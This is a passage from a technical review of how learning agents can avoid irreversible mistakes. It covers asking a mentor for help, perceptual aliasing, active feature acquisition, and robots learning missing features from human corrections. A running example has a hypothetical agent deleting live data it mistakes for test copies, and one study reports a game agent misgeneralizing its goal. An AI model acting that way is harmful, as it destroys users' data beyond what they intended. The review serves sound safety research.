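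*μ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × *μ*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × … × *μ*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>, *y*<sub>*T*</sub>)

which is its chance of getting through all *T* rounds. Most learning theory adds payoffs up and requires only that the average loss per round shrink. By that standard, an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per round looks excellent, but it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

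The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The agent never observes *μ*, because in practice one finds out whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to carry an answer over from one input to another. The model assumes "local generalization":

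|*μ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *π* is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. If the agent faces *x* and copies what the mentor did at *x*′, the added danger is at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

Even so, no algorithm can succeed in every environment. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds with a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the range of inputs into many short sections and gives each its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Local generalization makes each mistake nearly harmless, but the harm adds up.

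For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an *L* of 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has an average chance of catastrophe of only 0.0025 percent, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm then works as follows:

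1. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. In each round it draws one and notes which action that policy proposes.
2. Among the earlier inputs at which it asked and the mentor chose that action, it finds the nearest. If even that one is too far away, it asks.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. In a small, random share of rounds it asks anyway, and it reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor.

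The weights make mistakes rare and the distance check limits how bad each one can be, so both the regret and the rate of questions go to zero.

### When an action changes everything afterwards

The 2024 model requires the agent only to avoid disaster and compares it with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which the agent must also earn rewards and a single action can lead to a state from which the agent cannot return.

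They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Some earlier guarantees compare an agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as a success. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with the mentor, who starts from the same state but follows her own path, so an agent in Hell falls further behind her with every step.

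The new algorithm adds a distance check to any learner that does well when mistakes are recoverable. The agent asks the mentor and copies her if the current state is far from every earlier state where it asked and she took the action the learner now proposes. Otherwise it follows the learner. The average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero.

The bound on the share of questions shrinks very slowly. If a state has *n* dimensions, the bound after *T* steps is roughly proportional to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>. With ten dimensions, halving it takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that examples collected in advance could improve the bounds a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

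### Asking when the worst plausible model looks bad

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use pessimism instead of distance. Their agent assigns a probability to each model in a large set of world-models that predict observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold *β*, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

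To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do from this point. It lets the mentor decide if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

Suppose the disk agent has two models and gives the first a probability of 0.95. In the first model, every volume labelled "test" is a test copy, and deleting one is worth 10. In the second, one such volume in twenty holds live data, and deleting one is worth −40.5 on average. If *β* is 0.9, the first model's probability exceeds it, so the agent considers only that model and deletes the volume. If *β* is 0.99, the agent considers both models. Deleting then has a worst-case average of −40.5, so the agent leaves the volume alone or asks.

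Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for any event that a program within set limits of time and memory could recognize, and designers do not have to describe the event in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event occurs, after which all reward stops. No evidence from before the event can rule this model out, so the agent goes on avoiding the event. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. But the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

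In this design, the mentor takes the action herself instead of approving the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter give a good reason for this. A person may be very unlikely to stumble into a complicated failure, yet fail to recognize the steps towards it when someone else takes them.

### A dangerous case at distance zero

All these methods assume that the mentor decides from the same information as the agent. The mentor's policy is a function of the agent's input in both papers by Plaut and colleagues, and of the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards in Cohen and Hutter's paper.

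If the disk agent's mentor sees only the label "test", this assumption is correct, but the guarantee offers little protection. She deletes live data too, so an agent that copies her has no regret even when it does the same. If she also sees who owns each volume, she can delete the test copies and keep the live data. This makes her a better mentor, but her choices are no longer a function of the label, so the guarantees do not apply.

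The 2024 algorithm would go wrong after the first volume labelled "test". The agent asks about that volume because it has nothing to compare it with. The volume is probably a test copy, so the mentor deletes it. Every later volume with that label is at distance zero from the first, so the distance check never makes the agent ask about deleting one.

The random questions do not fix this. The mentor keeps 5 percent of these volumes, so the candidate "always delete" disagrees with her 5 percent of the time and "always keep" 95 percent of the time, and the agent learns to delete. If it handles 100 such volumes without asking, it has a 0.6 percent chance of destroying no live data.

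Cohen and Hutter's agent remembers everything it has observed, so its encoding never loses a distinction. But if live volumes and test copies look the same until they are deleted, the agent's history cannot express the event "deleting live data". It can express "deleting a volume labelled 'test'", and that event has a precedent as soon as the mentor deletes one such volume.

A skilled mentor makes this worse. She deletes only test copies, so every deletion the agent sees is harmless, and the agent cannot represent that she was choosing the safe ones. In the example with *β* at 0.99, 33 harmless deletions are enough to drop the second model from the set, and the agent then starts deleting on its own.

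### Whether a better encoding helps

Plaut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. The input can be any encoding of the agent's situation, and at least one encoding must satisfy local generalization. The agent does not need to know which one, as long as it can tell how far the current input is from earlier ones. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart.

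This reply is fair when the agent's raw data contain the difference, as when a directory listing shows files written this morning. But if the X-ray machine rounds both spots to 3 mm, every encoding of its reading puts them at the same point. An encoding of the patient's real condition would separate them, but the agent would need the missing information to measure that distance. The 2025 paper lists full observability and perfect distance measurements among its limiting assumptions. It compares the second to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

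A novelty detector may miss a difference from the training data even when the raw data contain it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to head right and ignored the coin. A second agent, trained on the new kind of level, acted as the mentor.

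Some versions of the agent asked for help when they were unsure which action to take. Others asked when a novelty detector rated the screen image, or the agent's internal encoding of it, as unusual. All of them did better than an agent without help. But an agent that asked equally often at random moments clearly beat the versions that relied on uncertainty, and did about as well as those that relied on novelty. The versions that relied on uncertainty mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. The detector that used the screen image was barely better than asking at random, possibly because the coin takes up few pixels.

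The researchers then trained two rules for asking on the new levels, an advantage a real agent would rarely have. With the rule that used the screen image, the agent asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used the agent's encoding, it asked in 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. This second rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where many of the coins were, which suggests that the encoding did not include the coin.

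Both rules scored far higher than every other method, so a high score does not show that an agent recognizes the critical case. Trinh and colleagues studied only one game and one training method, and they inferred what the encoding contained from how the rules behaved. Still, the result fits the theory, because even though the coin was on the agent's screen, asking for help when its own encoding was novel worked no better than asking at random.

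### What the theory can show about real agents

The positive results show that an agent can sometimes avoid irreversible mistakes without asking for help forever, but not that any existing agent will. They describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, and they require a set of candidate policies or world-models that includes the right one. A language-model agent has no explicit list of either. The results also guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

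The limit set by aliasing applies more directly to real agents because it does not depend on how they work. To have a human look at 99 percent of the live volumes, the disk agent must also send her 99 percent of the test copies. If it asks less as it gains experience, as these algorithms are designed to do, it will send her fewer of the live volumes too. If asking was worthwhile for the first volume, it remains so for the thousandth, until the agent has a feature that distinguishes live volumes from test copies.

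## Experiments on choosing which features to acquire

The disk agent could ask a human less often if it had a feature that separates live volumes from test copies. Candidates might include the volume's owner, its recent network traffic and the result of a test query, each of which takes time or money to obtain. Programs for active feature acquisition choose such measurements case by case, decide when to stop, and then predict a label, such as "live" or a medical diagnosis. Researchers can test these programs on existing records by hiding the features, penalizing the program for each one it reveals, and counting its mistakes.

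### The formal problem

The standard definition appears in *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for these programs. A case has features *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*d*</sub> and a label *y*, and measuring feature *a* costs *c*<sub>*a*</sub>. The program records the set *S* of features it has measured as a mask, a row of zeros and ones with a 1 for each measured feature. The mask lets it tell a measured value of 0 from a missing one. At each step the program either measures another feature or stops, and a predictor *f* then guesses the label from the measured values *x*<sub>*S*</sub>. The goal is to minimize

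E[loss(*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>), *y*) + *α* · *c*(*S*)], with *c*(*S*) ≤ *B* in every case

where *c*(*S*) is the total cost of the measured features. *B* is a hard budget, the most the program may spend on one case. The price *α* creates a soft budget, under which the program can spend little on easy cases and a lot on hard ones. If *α* is zero, only the hard limit matters and the program has no reason to stop early.

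Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026) prove in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* that, at the same average cost, the best policy with a soft budget never has a higher expected loss than the best policy with a hard one. On one synthetic dataset, their method reached 94.5 percent accuracy at an average cost of 4.61 with a soft budget. With a hard budget of 5 it reached 86.5 percent, and it needed a hard budget of 7 to match the soft-budget result. Researchers who compare a soft-budget method with a hard-budget one can therefore mistake an advantage of the soft budget for an advantage of the method.

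Each measurement lets the program distinguish between cases it had treated alike. If there are 20 yes-or-no features, and each can be "yes", "no" or unmeasured, the program can be in about 3.5 billion states. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, explain that finding the best policy is intractable in general, even for a program that knows all the probabilities. Practical methods therefore approximate it.

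### How programs choose the next feature

Greedy methods rate each feature as if it were the last one they would measure. Most of them use conditional mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about the label:

I(*y*; *x*<sub>*a*</sub> | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>) = H(*y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>) − E[H(*y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>, *x*<sub>*a*</sub>)]

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The program measures the feature that gives the most information per unit of cost. It makes the same single-step assumption as Russell and Wefald, but values each measurement in bits of information instead of payoff.

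Researchers commonly estimate this quantity in two ways. EDDI (2019) uses a generative model to fill in plausible values for an unmeasured feature, then averages the drop in entropy over those values. DIME (2024) reveals features in the training data, records how much the predictor's loss drops each time, and trains a network to predict that drop using only what was visible before the reveal.

Reinforcement learning can take later measurements into account when choosing the next one. *Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less* (2017) treats each case as an episode in which an agent picks features one at a time until it chooses to stop. After each pick, the agent receives the feature's value and a penalty set for that feature. At the end, it gets a reward that depends on how well a classifier does with the chosen features. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the agent's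 choices. The agent can learn that a feature useless on its own is a good first choice, but training is difficult because the main reward comes only at the end of an episode.

Other methods look ahead without reinforcement learning. AACO, from 2024, finds training cases that resemble the current one in the features measured so far. It uses them to compare many groups of further features and picks the group with the lowest expected loss plus cost. It then measures one feature from that group and repeats the process. AACO evaluates features jointly, but it treats each group as a fixed list, so it cannot account for the value of a plan such as "measure A, then B if A is high and C if A is low". Hybrid methods train a policy using a model of the unmeasured features, for example to generate extra practice episodes.

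### A feature that looks worthless on its own

*Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which greedy selection is certain to do worse than the best plan. The data have *d* random yes-or-no features and one indicator, a number from 1 to *d*. The label equals the feature that the indicator points to. The best plan takes two measurements, first the indicator and then that feature.

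The indicator alone reveals nothing about the label, so a greedy program never starts with it. With four yes-or-no features, the information gains in bits are:

| Next measurement | Before any other | After one yes-or-no feature |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator | 0 | 0.20 |
| A yes-or-no feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The greedy program measures one of the four features, then the indicator, and then the feature the indicator points to, unless it has already measured that one. This takes 3 − 1/*d* measurements on average, or 2.75 here. A program that had to measure the same features in every case would need all five.

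The greedy program needs less than one extra measurement on average, but under a hard budget of two it is right only 62.5 percent of the time, while the best plan is always right. A greedy program that chooses features by expected accuracy instead of bits of information does no better, even with an unlimited budget. It is right 62.5 percent of the time after one feature, and no single further measurement raises that, so it stops if measurements cost anything.

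The example also shows how a compact representation can make different cases look the same. Aronsson and colleagues explain that when features are independent of each other given the label, a program can forget their values and keep only the mask and the current probability of each label. Forgetting the indicator's value would be a mistake, because it determines which feature the program needs to measure next, even though both labels remain equally likely whether it reads 1 or 2.

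Norcliffe and colleagues prove that the problem affects any score that averages over the other unmeasured features before rating a candidate. They also point out that information gain can favour the wrong feature even for a single step. For three diagnoses, probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent have lower entropy than probabilities of 70, 15 and 15 percent, but a doctor who has to name one diagnosis would be right more often in the second case.

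### Adaptive submodularity

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee for some problems. A measure of progress is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from measuring a feature never rises as the program measures more features. In 2011 Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause proved that if this holds and no measurement is expected to reduce progress, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the expected progress of the best policy with the same budget.

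The indicator violates the condition because its gain rises from 0 to 0.20 bits once the program has measured another feature. The names of a disk volume's owner and creator also violate it if neither name is informative until the agent can compare them. According to Aronsson and colleagues, information gain can violate the condition even when features are independent given the label, and accuracy can violate it too. The 63 percent guarantee therefore does not apply to the most common greedy methods, though they may still do well on a particular dataset.

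One alternative is to keep the greedy procedure and change the score. EC², which Golovin, Krause and a colleague introduced in 2010, gives every pair of possible cases with different labels a weight equal to the product of the two cases' probabilities. A measurement removes every pair in which at least one case contradicts the result, and the program picks the feature that removes the most weight per unit of cost.

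This score is adaptive submodular and solves the indicator problem. With four yes-or-no features, the total weight starts at 0.25. Measuring one of these features reduces it to 0.059 on average, and measuring the indicator reduces it to 0.016, so the program measures the indicator first.

However, the guarantee is about removing pairs, which is not quite the same as predicting well. Suppose each case also has a serial number that is unrelated to the label and takes one of a hundred equally common values. Reading it rules out 99 percent of the possible cases and leaves a weight of only 0.000025, so the program would read the serial number first.

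### Whether lookahead repays its computation

Schütz and colleagues built AFABench to find out how much lookahead helps in practice. It contains four synthetic datasets and nine real ones. The real ones include records of diabetes, kidney disease and intensive care, a bank's marketing data and small images. The number of features ranges from 16 for the bank data to 784 for images in which each pixel is a feature. In the main comparison, every method uses the same predictor, so differences in accuracy come from the choice of features. The comparison covers three greedy methods, four versions of reinforcement learning, AACO and two methods that use the same list of features for every case.

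One of the synthetic datasets, CUBE-NM, extends the indicator idea. A context feature shows which of several blocks of ten features contains information about the label, and the other blocks are noise. If the data have no noise within the informative block and each measurement costs 1, the average number of measurements needed for perfect accuracy is:

| Blocks | Greedy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
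| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |

In the experiments with five blocks, OL was the only reinforcement-learning method that regularly measured the context feature, and it did not always do so first. JAFA, another reinforcement-learning method, never measured it. AACO never measured it either, because AACO takes the most useful single feature from its chosen group, but AACO still did better than the greedy methods.

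With soft budgets, the greedy methods were often among the best, but lookahead had a clear advantage on CUBE-NM, a dataset of clothing images and data from an HIV trial. AACO did well on all three. Reinforcement learning generally did not match AACO, and its results varied a lot between runs. With hard budgets, the advantage of lookahead was smaller. A fixed list of features was among the best methods on the diabetes, intensive-care and bank data, so even adapting to the individual case gained little there.

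Reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training, while AACO searches through groups of features again for each decision. Schütz and colleagues conclude that many real datasets have little structure that lookahead could exploit, and that greedy methods are a strong choice for those datasets because they train much faster. The experiments mostly used the settings published with each method, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

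### What newer methods add

SEFA, a method developed by Norcliffe and colleagues, generates many possible values for the unmeasured features. For each set of values, it calculates how strongly each feature affects the predicted probability of each label, giving more weight to more likely labels. It then measures the feature with the highest average score. The researchers tested it on three synthetic tasks in which one feature determines which of the others matter. The table shows how many measurements each method made before it had all the relevant features.

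| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SEFA | 4.02 | 4.10 | 5.08 |
| DIME (greedy) | 4.08 | 4.58 | 5.67 |
| OL (reinforcement learning) | 4.20 | 4.85 | 5.85 |
| Same order for every case | 6.01 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

The differences were smaller on real data. On the task of sorting Californian house prices into four ranges, SEFA averaged 67.6 percent accuracy over the whole sequence of measurements, compared with 66.1 percent for DIME.

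Aronsson and Chehreghani train a policy by calculating how a small change in each choice of feature would affect the final loss, including through later measurements. They can do this because the training data already contain every feature, so "measuring" one only changes the mask of observed features. For this calculation, their method, NM-PPG, temporarily treats each choice as a set of weights between 0 and 1, but the training episodes themselves still use whole features.

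They compared it with seven other methods on eight real datasets and four synthetic ones designed so that lookahead helps. The scores below summarize predictive performance over a range of costs, and higher is better.

| Method | Synthetic, soft budget | Real, soft budget | Synthetic, hard budget | Real, hard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL (reinforcement learning) | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
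| SEFA | 0.873 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| GDFS (greedy) | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |
| AACO | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |

With a soft budget, NM-PPG beats the greedy method by 0.23 on the synthetic data but by only 0.023 on the real data. With a hard budget, its lead on the real data is 0.003. SEFA outperformed GDFS in tests by SEFA's developers but does worse than GDFS on the real data here. These results suggest that the choice of datasets and the way researchers adapt a rival method can matter as much as the method itself. Still, NM-PPG learned a useful strategy on medical data, starting with screening measurements that had no immediate predictive value and using them to decide which laboratory tests to run.

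Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, train a student program to imitate a teacher that has the true label and all the hidden values. The teacher ranks features by how much each would reduce the predictor's error. The student uses only the features measured so far. On data from patients with brain tumours, the student achieved 90 percent of the possible gain in accuracy at less than a quarter of the full acquisition cost.

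The experiment also provides a rare measurement of aliasing, which occurs when two patients look the same to the student but the teacher picks a different test for each. Meng and colleagues compared the teacher's choices for patients with similar visible data and estimated that the best possible student could agree with the teacher between 30 and 53 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Changing the student's architecture or the predictor made little difference, and they conclude that the student mainly lacks information.

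Predictions can be good even when agreement is low, because several tests may be almost equally good. Students trained by a teacher that had access to the hidden values but not the label were only about 1 percentage point less accurate. The teacher also looks only one step ahead, so in the indicator problem it would never choose the indicator first, and its student would not learn to either.

Knowing when to stop may be harder than choosing the next feature. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) compares eight methods on a task with five possible diagnoses and a budget of $30 per patient. The best method, which weighs information gain against cost, was right 44.6 percent of the time and spent $26.65 on average. AACO was right 42.8 percent of the time and spent $23.71. These two methods and three others never stopped before the budget ran out. DIME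 stopped after 0.4 measurements on average and was right 14.8 percent of the time. OL measured nothing and was right 14.1 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. OL was built for hard budgets, so its failure may be due to how the researchers adapted it.

### Learning from incomplete records

Most of these experiments train programs on complete records, but hospital records usually contain only the tests that a doctor ordered. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program trained on records with gaps can learn not to look ahead.

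Suppose a context feature shows which of two other features equals the label. Measuring any of these three features uses 1 unit of a budget of 2. Measuring a fourth feature, which matches the label 75 percent of the time, uses both units. The best plan is to measure the context feature and then the feature it points to, which always equals the label.

Now suppose each feature is missing from a training record with probability *p*. After measuring the context, the program often has to guess because the record lacks the feature it needs. The plan's average accuracy in training is therefore 1 − *p*/2. If more than half of the values are missing, this is below 75 percent, and the program learns to acquire the fourth feature instead. It will still do so when every feature is available, no matter how many records it trained on. Rezvan and colleagues call this error aliasing, because the program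 learns a single value for records with different gaps.

Using only complete records would avoid the error but may leave few records. With 20 features and 30 percent of values missing, only about one record in 1,250 is complete. The alternative is to fill the gaps with a generative model. In tests of six methods on eight common datasets, missing values mainly harmed the methods that plan several steps ahead, and filling the gaps often restored their performance. The proofs assume that values go missing completely at random, which doesn't hold when doctors order tests for patients who seem to need them.

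*Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026) allows whether a value is missing to depend on recorded values, but not on the missing values themselves. It trains one model on many tasks with missing data. Given the records of a new task as input, the model chooses features without further training. It predicted better than methods trained separately for each task, especially when the records were few and had many missing values.

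A version that looks one step beyond the greedy choice did better still on 200 synthetic tasks. But it also did better on tasks where greedy selection should be enough, so part of its advantage may come from something other than lookahead. The model measures a fixed number of features that all cost the same, so it does not learn when to stop.

### Unequal mistakes and the option to defer

Almost all these experiments count every wrong prediction equally, which can reverse the ranking of two features. The disk agent, for example, has two free checks. The lenient one clears every test copy and provides 0.119 bits of information. The strict one clears only half the test copies but no live data, and provides 0.048 bits. A greedy program would pick the lenient check, as would one that maximizes accuracy, but only the strict check has any value when deleting live data loses 1,000. The formal problem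 allows for unequal losses, so this limitation is only in the experiments.

Most of the programs also have to make a prediction in the end, however unsure they are. A few studies combine measuring with an option to pass. In *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012), each stage either classifies a case or "rejects" it, which only sends it to the next stage for a further measurement. The system in *Budgeted Classification with Rejection* (2022) can decline to answer. It acquires features in stages and answers early if it is confident. Its designers try to balance cost, accuracy and the share of cases the system answers, but they don't consider how well anyone would handle the cases it declines.

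The systems of Montreuil and colleagues commit to an expert before seeing the information they acquire, and the program in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* acquires only experts' answers. None of these four studies tests a program that measures features one at a time and can then hand the case to a human with a known error rate.

In principle, this needs only a second way of stopping, whose expected loss is the human's loss plus the fee for involving them. Combining the check with deferral would help the disk agent. Suppose the strict check costs 1 and deferring to a human who knows the answer costs 4. The agent averages 3.75 if it uses only the check and 5.5 if it always defers. If it deletes the volumes that the check clears and defers on the rest, it averages 6.4.

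All of these calculations rely on the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor assigns probability 1 to every volume labelled "test" being a test copy, the calculated information gain of any further feature is zero, and a program that is penalized for each measurement makes none. The list of features is also fixed in advance, so even a program that has learned that the label may be wrong cannot make a measurement that isn't on the list.

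## Detecting and adding a missing feature

If the agent's list lacks the feature that separates live volumes from test copies, the agent has to notice that something is missing and then find a source for the feature. The first sign may be a reward that contradicts the agent's estimates, a correction from a person, or new data in which two features that always occurred together no longer do.

### Rewards that contradict the agent's estimates

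A reinforcement-learning agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each of its internal states. After every step it can compute an error:

error = reward received + discounted value of the next state − earlier estimate

In the eight-position corridor, the agent could not tell the third position from the sixth. Suppose reaching the right-hand end earns a reward of 100, and each earlier step is worth 10 percent less than the one after it. Moving right is worth 65.6 from the third position and 90 from the sixth. If the two positions share an estimate between these values, it is too high at the third position, so the error there is negative.

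Whitehead and Ballard based their Lion algorithm on such overestimates. Before their block-stacking robot acts, it shifts its attention several times to collect different internal descriptions of the same scene. It then acts on the description with the highest value. A result below the estimate suggests that the description covers different situations, so the algorithm resets the description's value to zero and the robot stops relying on it.

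The robot cautiously avoids ambiguous descriptions but never learns what separates the situations they cover, so the method works only if every situation has at least one unambiguous description. Outcomes also must not depend on chance, because bad luck can make a result fall short even when the description is unambiguous. The algorithm reacts to differences in value, so it would reject the merged corridor position even though moving right is correct in both places.

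Lonnie Chrisman's 1992 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* introduced a method that adds the missing distinction instead. The agent learns a model that predicts its next observations and uses it to keep track of things it can no longer see. A robot that sees only forward could then remember that it has just driven past a battery charger. To find aliased states, the method compares what follows each state in different batches of experience, and splits a state in two if the batches differ by more than chance would explain.

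The new distinction comes from memory, so it helps only if an earlier observation contained it. The method looks for failed predictions of observations, not of rewards, and may add distinctions that don't affect what the agent should do. According to *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, this and several similar methods need very many training steps.

*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) applies the idea to camera images. The agent starts by treating all images as one class. It analyses the rewards it has earned to find classes that mix images needing different reactions. It splits each of these classes using the local visual feature, such as a corner or a patch of texture, that best separates the images, and repeats the process until no such classes remain. When no single feature is enough, it combines features in a particular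 spatial arrangement. The method solved three simulated navigation tasks, but it tended to overfit because it could not undo a split that proved useless. Merging similar classes back together removed useless features and helped the agent generalize.

All these methods learn from the results of acting. The disk agent would see its first large negative error only after deleting live data, on average at about the twentieth deletion. A person who stops a deletion in time provides the same evidence without the data loss.

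### Asking a person to teach a feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe feature expansive reward learning, a method for learning from such interventions. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table and scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. A person who dislikes the path can push the arm, and the robot normally responds by changing the weights. But if she wants the cup kept away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, no choice of weights will capture what she wants.

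To detect this, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖*a*<sub>actual</sub>‖² − ‖*a*<sub>smallest</sub>‖²)

Suppose the person pushes the robot's arm with a strength of 10. If she pushes it down, nearly all her effort changes its height, and the smallest push with the same effect on height might be 9.8. The squares of these two strengths differ by about 4. If she pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, its height hardly changes, and a push of 1 might have had the same effect on height. The difference between the squares is now 99, so the robot's confidence is about 25 times lower. When its confidence is below a chosen threshold, the robot asks her to teach it a new feature. It then uses her original push to set the new feature's weight.

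People find it hard to give exact numerical values for a feature, so they teach it with "feature traces" instead. For the laptop, the person places the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily along the way. It trains a small neural network *φ* to predict that an earlier state *s* on the trace has a higher value than a later state *s*′, using

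P(*s* is higher than *s*′) = exp(*φ*(*s*)) / [exp(*φ*(*s*)) + exp(*φ*(*s*′))]

A trace of 31 states, a typical length in the experiments, provides 465 such comparisons. Training also pushes all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value.

An expert taught six features to a real arm with seven joints:

- distance from the table
- whether the cup is upright
- distance from a laptop
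- distance from a laptop in positions not used in training
- distance from a person, with more room in front than at the side
- a penalty for passing over two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them

The researchers compared the learned features with the intended ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to learn the features for the table and for the laptop in its usual place. With ten traces, the feature for the two objects had the right general shape but lacked detail.

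Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features in a simulator, using a mouse and ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between their features and the expert's was not statistically significant, but twelve participants, all with a technical background, are too few to rule one out.

When the robot lacked only one feature and learned it from these novices, it modeled the person's preferences more accurately than a neural network trained on an expert's demonstrations. When it started with no features and had to combine several taught by novices, it had no reliable advantage over the network.

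These results cover what happens after the robot asks, not how often it asks at the right moment. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who pushes the robot's arm away may not know how to demonstrate what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort, for example, may be too abstract to teach this way.

Teaching an agent a new feature takes longer than making one decision for it, but the agent can reuse the feature. Suppose the disk agent can defer each volume to a knowledgeable human, which lowers its utility by 4 each time. It can instead learn a feature that identifies live data, which lowers its utility by 40 once and by 1 for each volume it checks. Average net utility per volume is 5.5 with deferral and 8.5 with the feature, before subtracting the 40 for learning it. The feature therefore gains 3 per volume, and learning it gives higher total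 utility than deferring from the fourteenth volume onward.

### A missing feature or a badly learned one

A robot that asks for a new feature whenever its confidence is low may learn the same one repeatedly. For example, it may learn to avoid a laptop in one position but fail to apply this when somebody moves the laptop. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the growing list of features can lead the robot to learn false connections. Their method checks whether an existing feature would explain a person's correction if that feature had moved with the object.

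The robot measures how far the laptop has moved. It shifts its planned path and the corrected path back by that distance, toward the laptop's old position, and recalculates its confidence for each feature. If a feature explains the shifted correction, the robot transfers it to the laptop's new position. If none does, it asks the person to teach it a new one.

In a simulated demonstration with a laptop and a vase, both features were 0 on the planned path and the corrected path, so neither explained the person's push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at 0, so the robot linked the push to the laptop feature.

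This demonstration covers one simple scene and gives no error rate. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and designers must choose the confidence threshold. It also does not handle features the robot learned wrongly because it had too little data.

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) lists three responses to low confidence: the robot can ignore the correction, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or halt and ask for help with its representation. If it learns in proportion and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its features explain the push, it changes its weights by about a tenth of the usual amount. Ignoring the push or learning from it slowly limits how badly the robot misreads the person, but the robot will still carry the cup over the laptop next time, because only asking can add the missing feature.

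### When two features come apart

An agent can sometimes find a missing distinction before anyone corrects it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the features or concepts behind an agent's goal break down as its picture of the world changes. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the old concept to the new situation. Theories of growing awareness are about how an agent's probabilities should change when it discovers a new distinction, while Armstrong asks what should happen to its goal.

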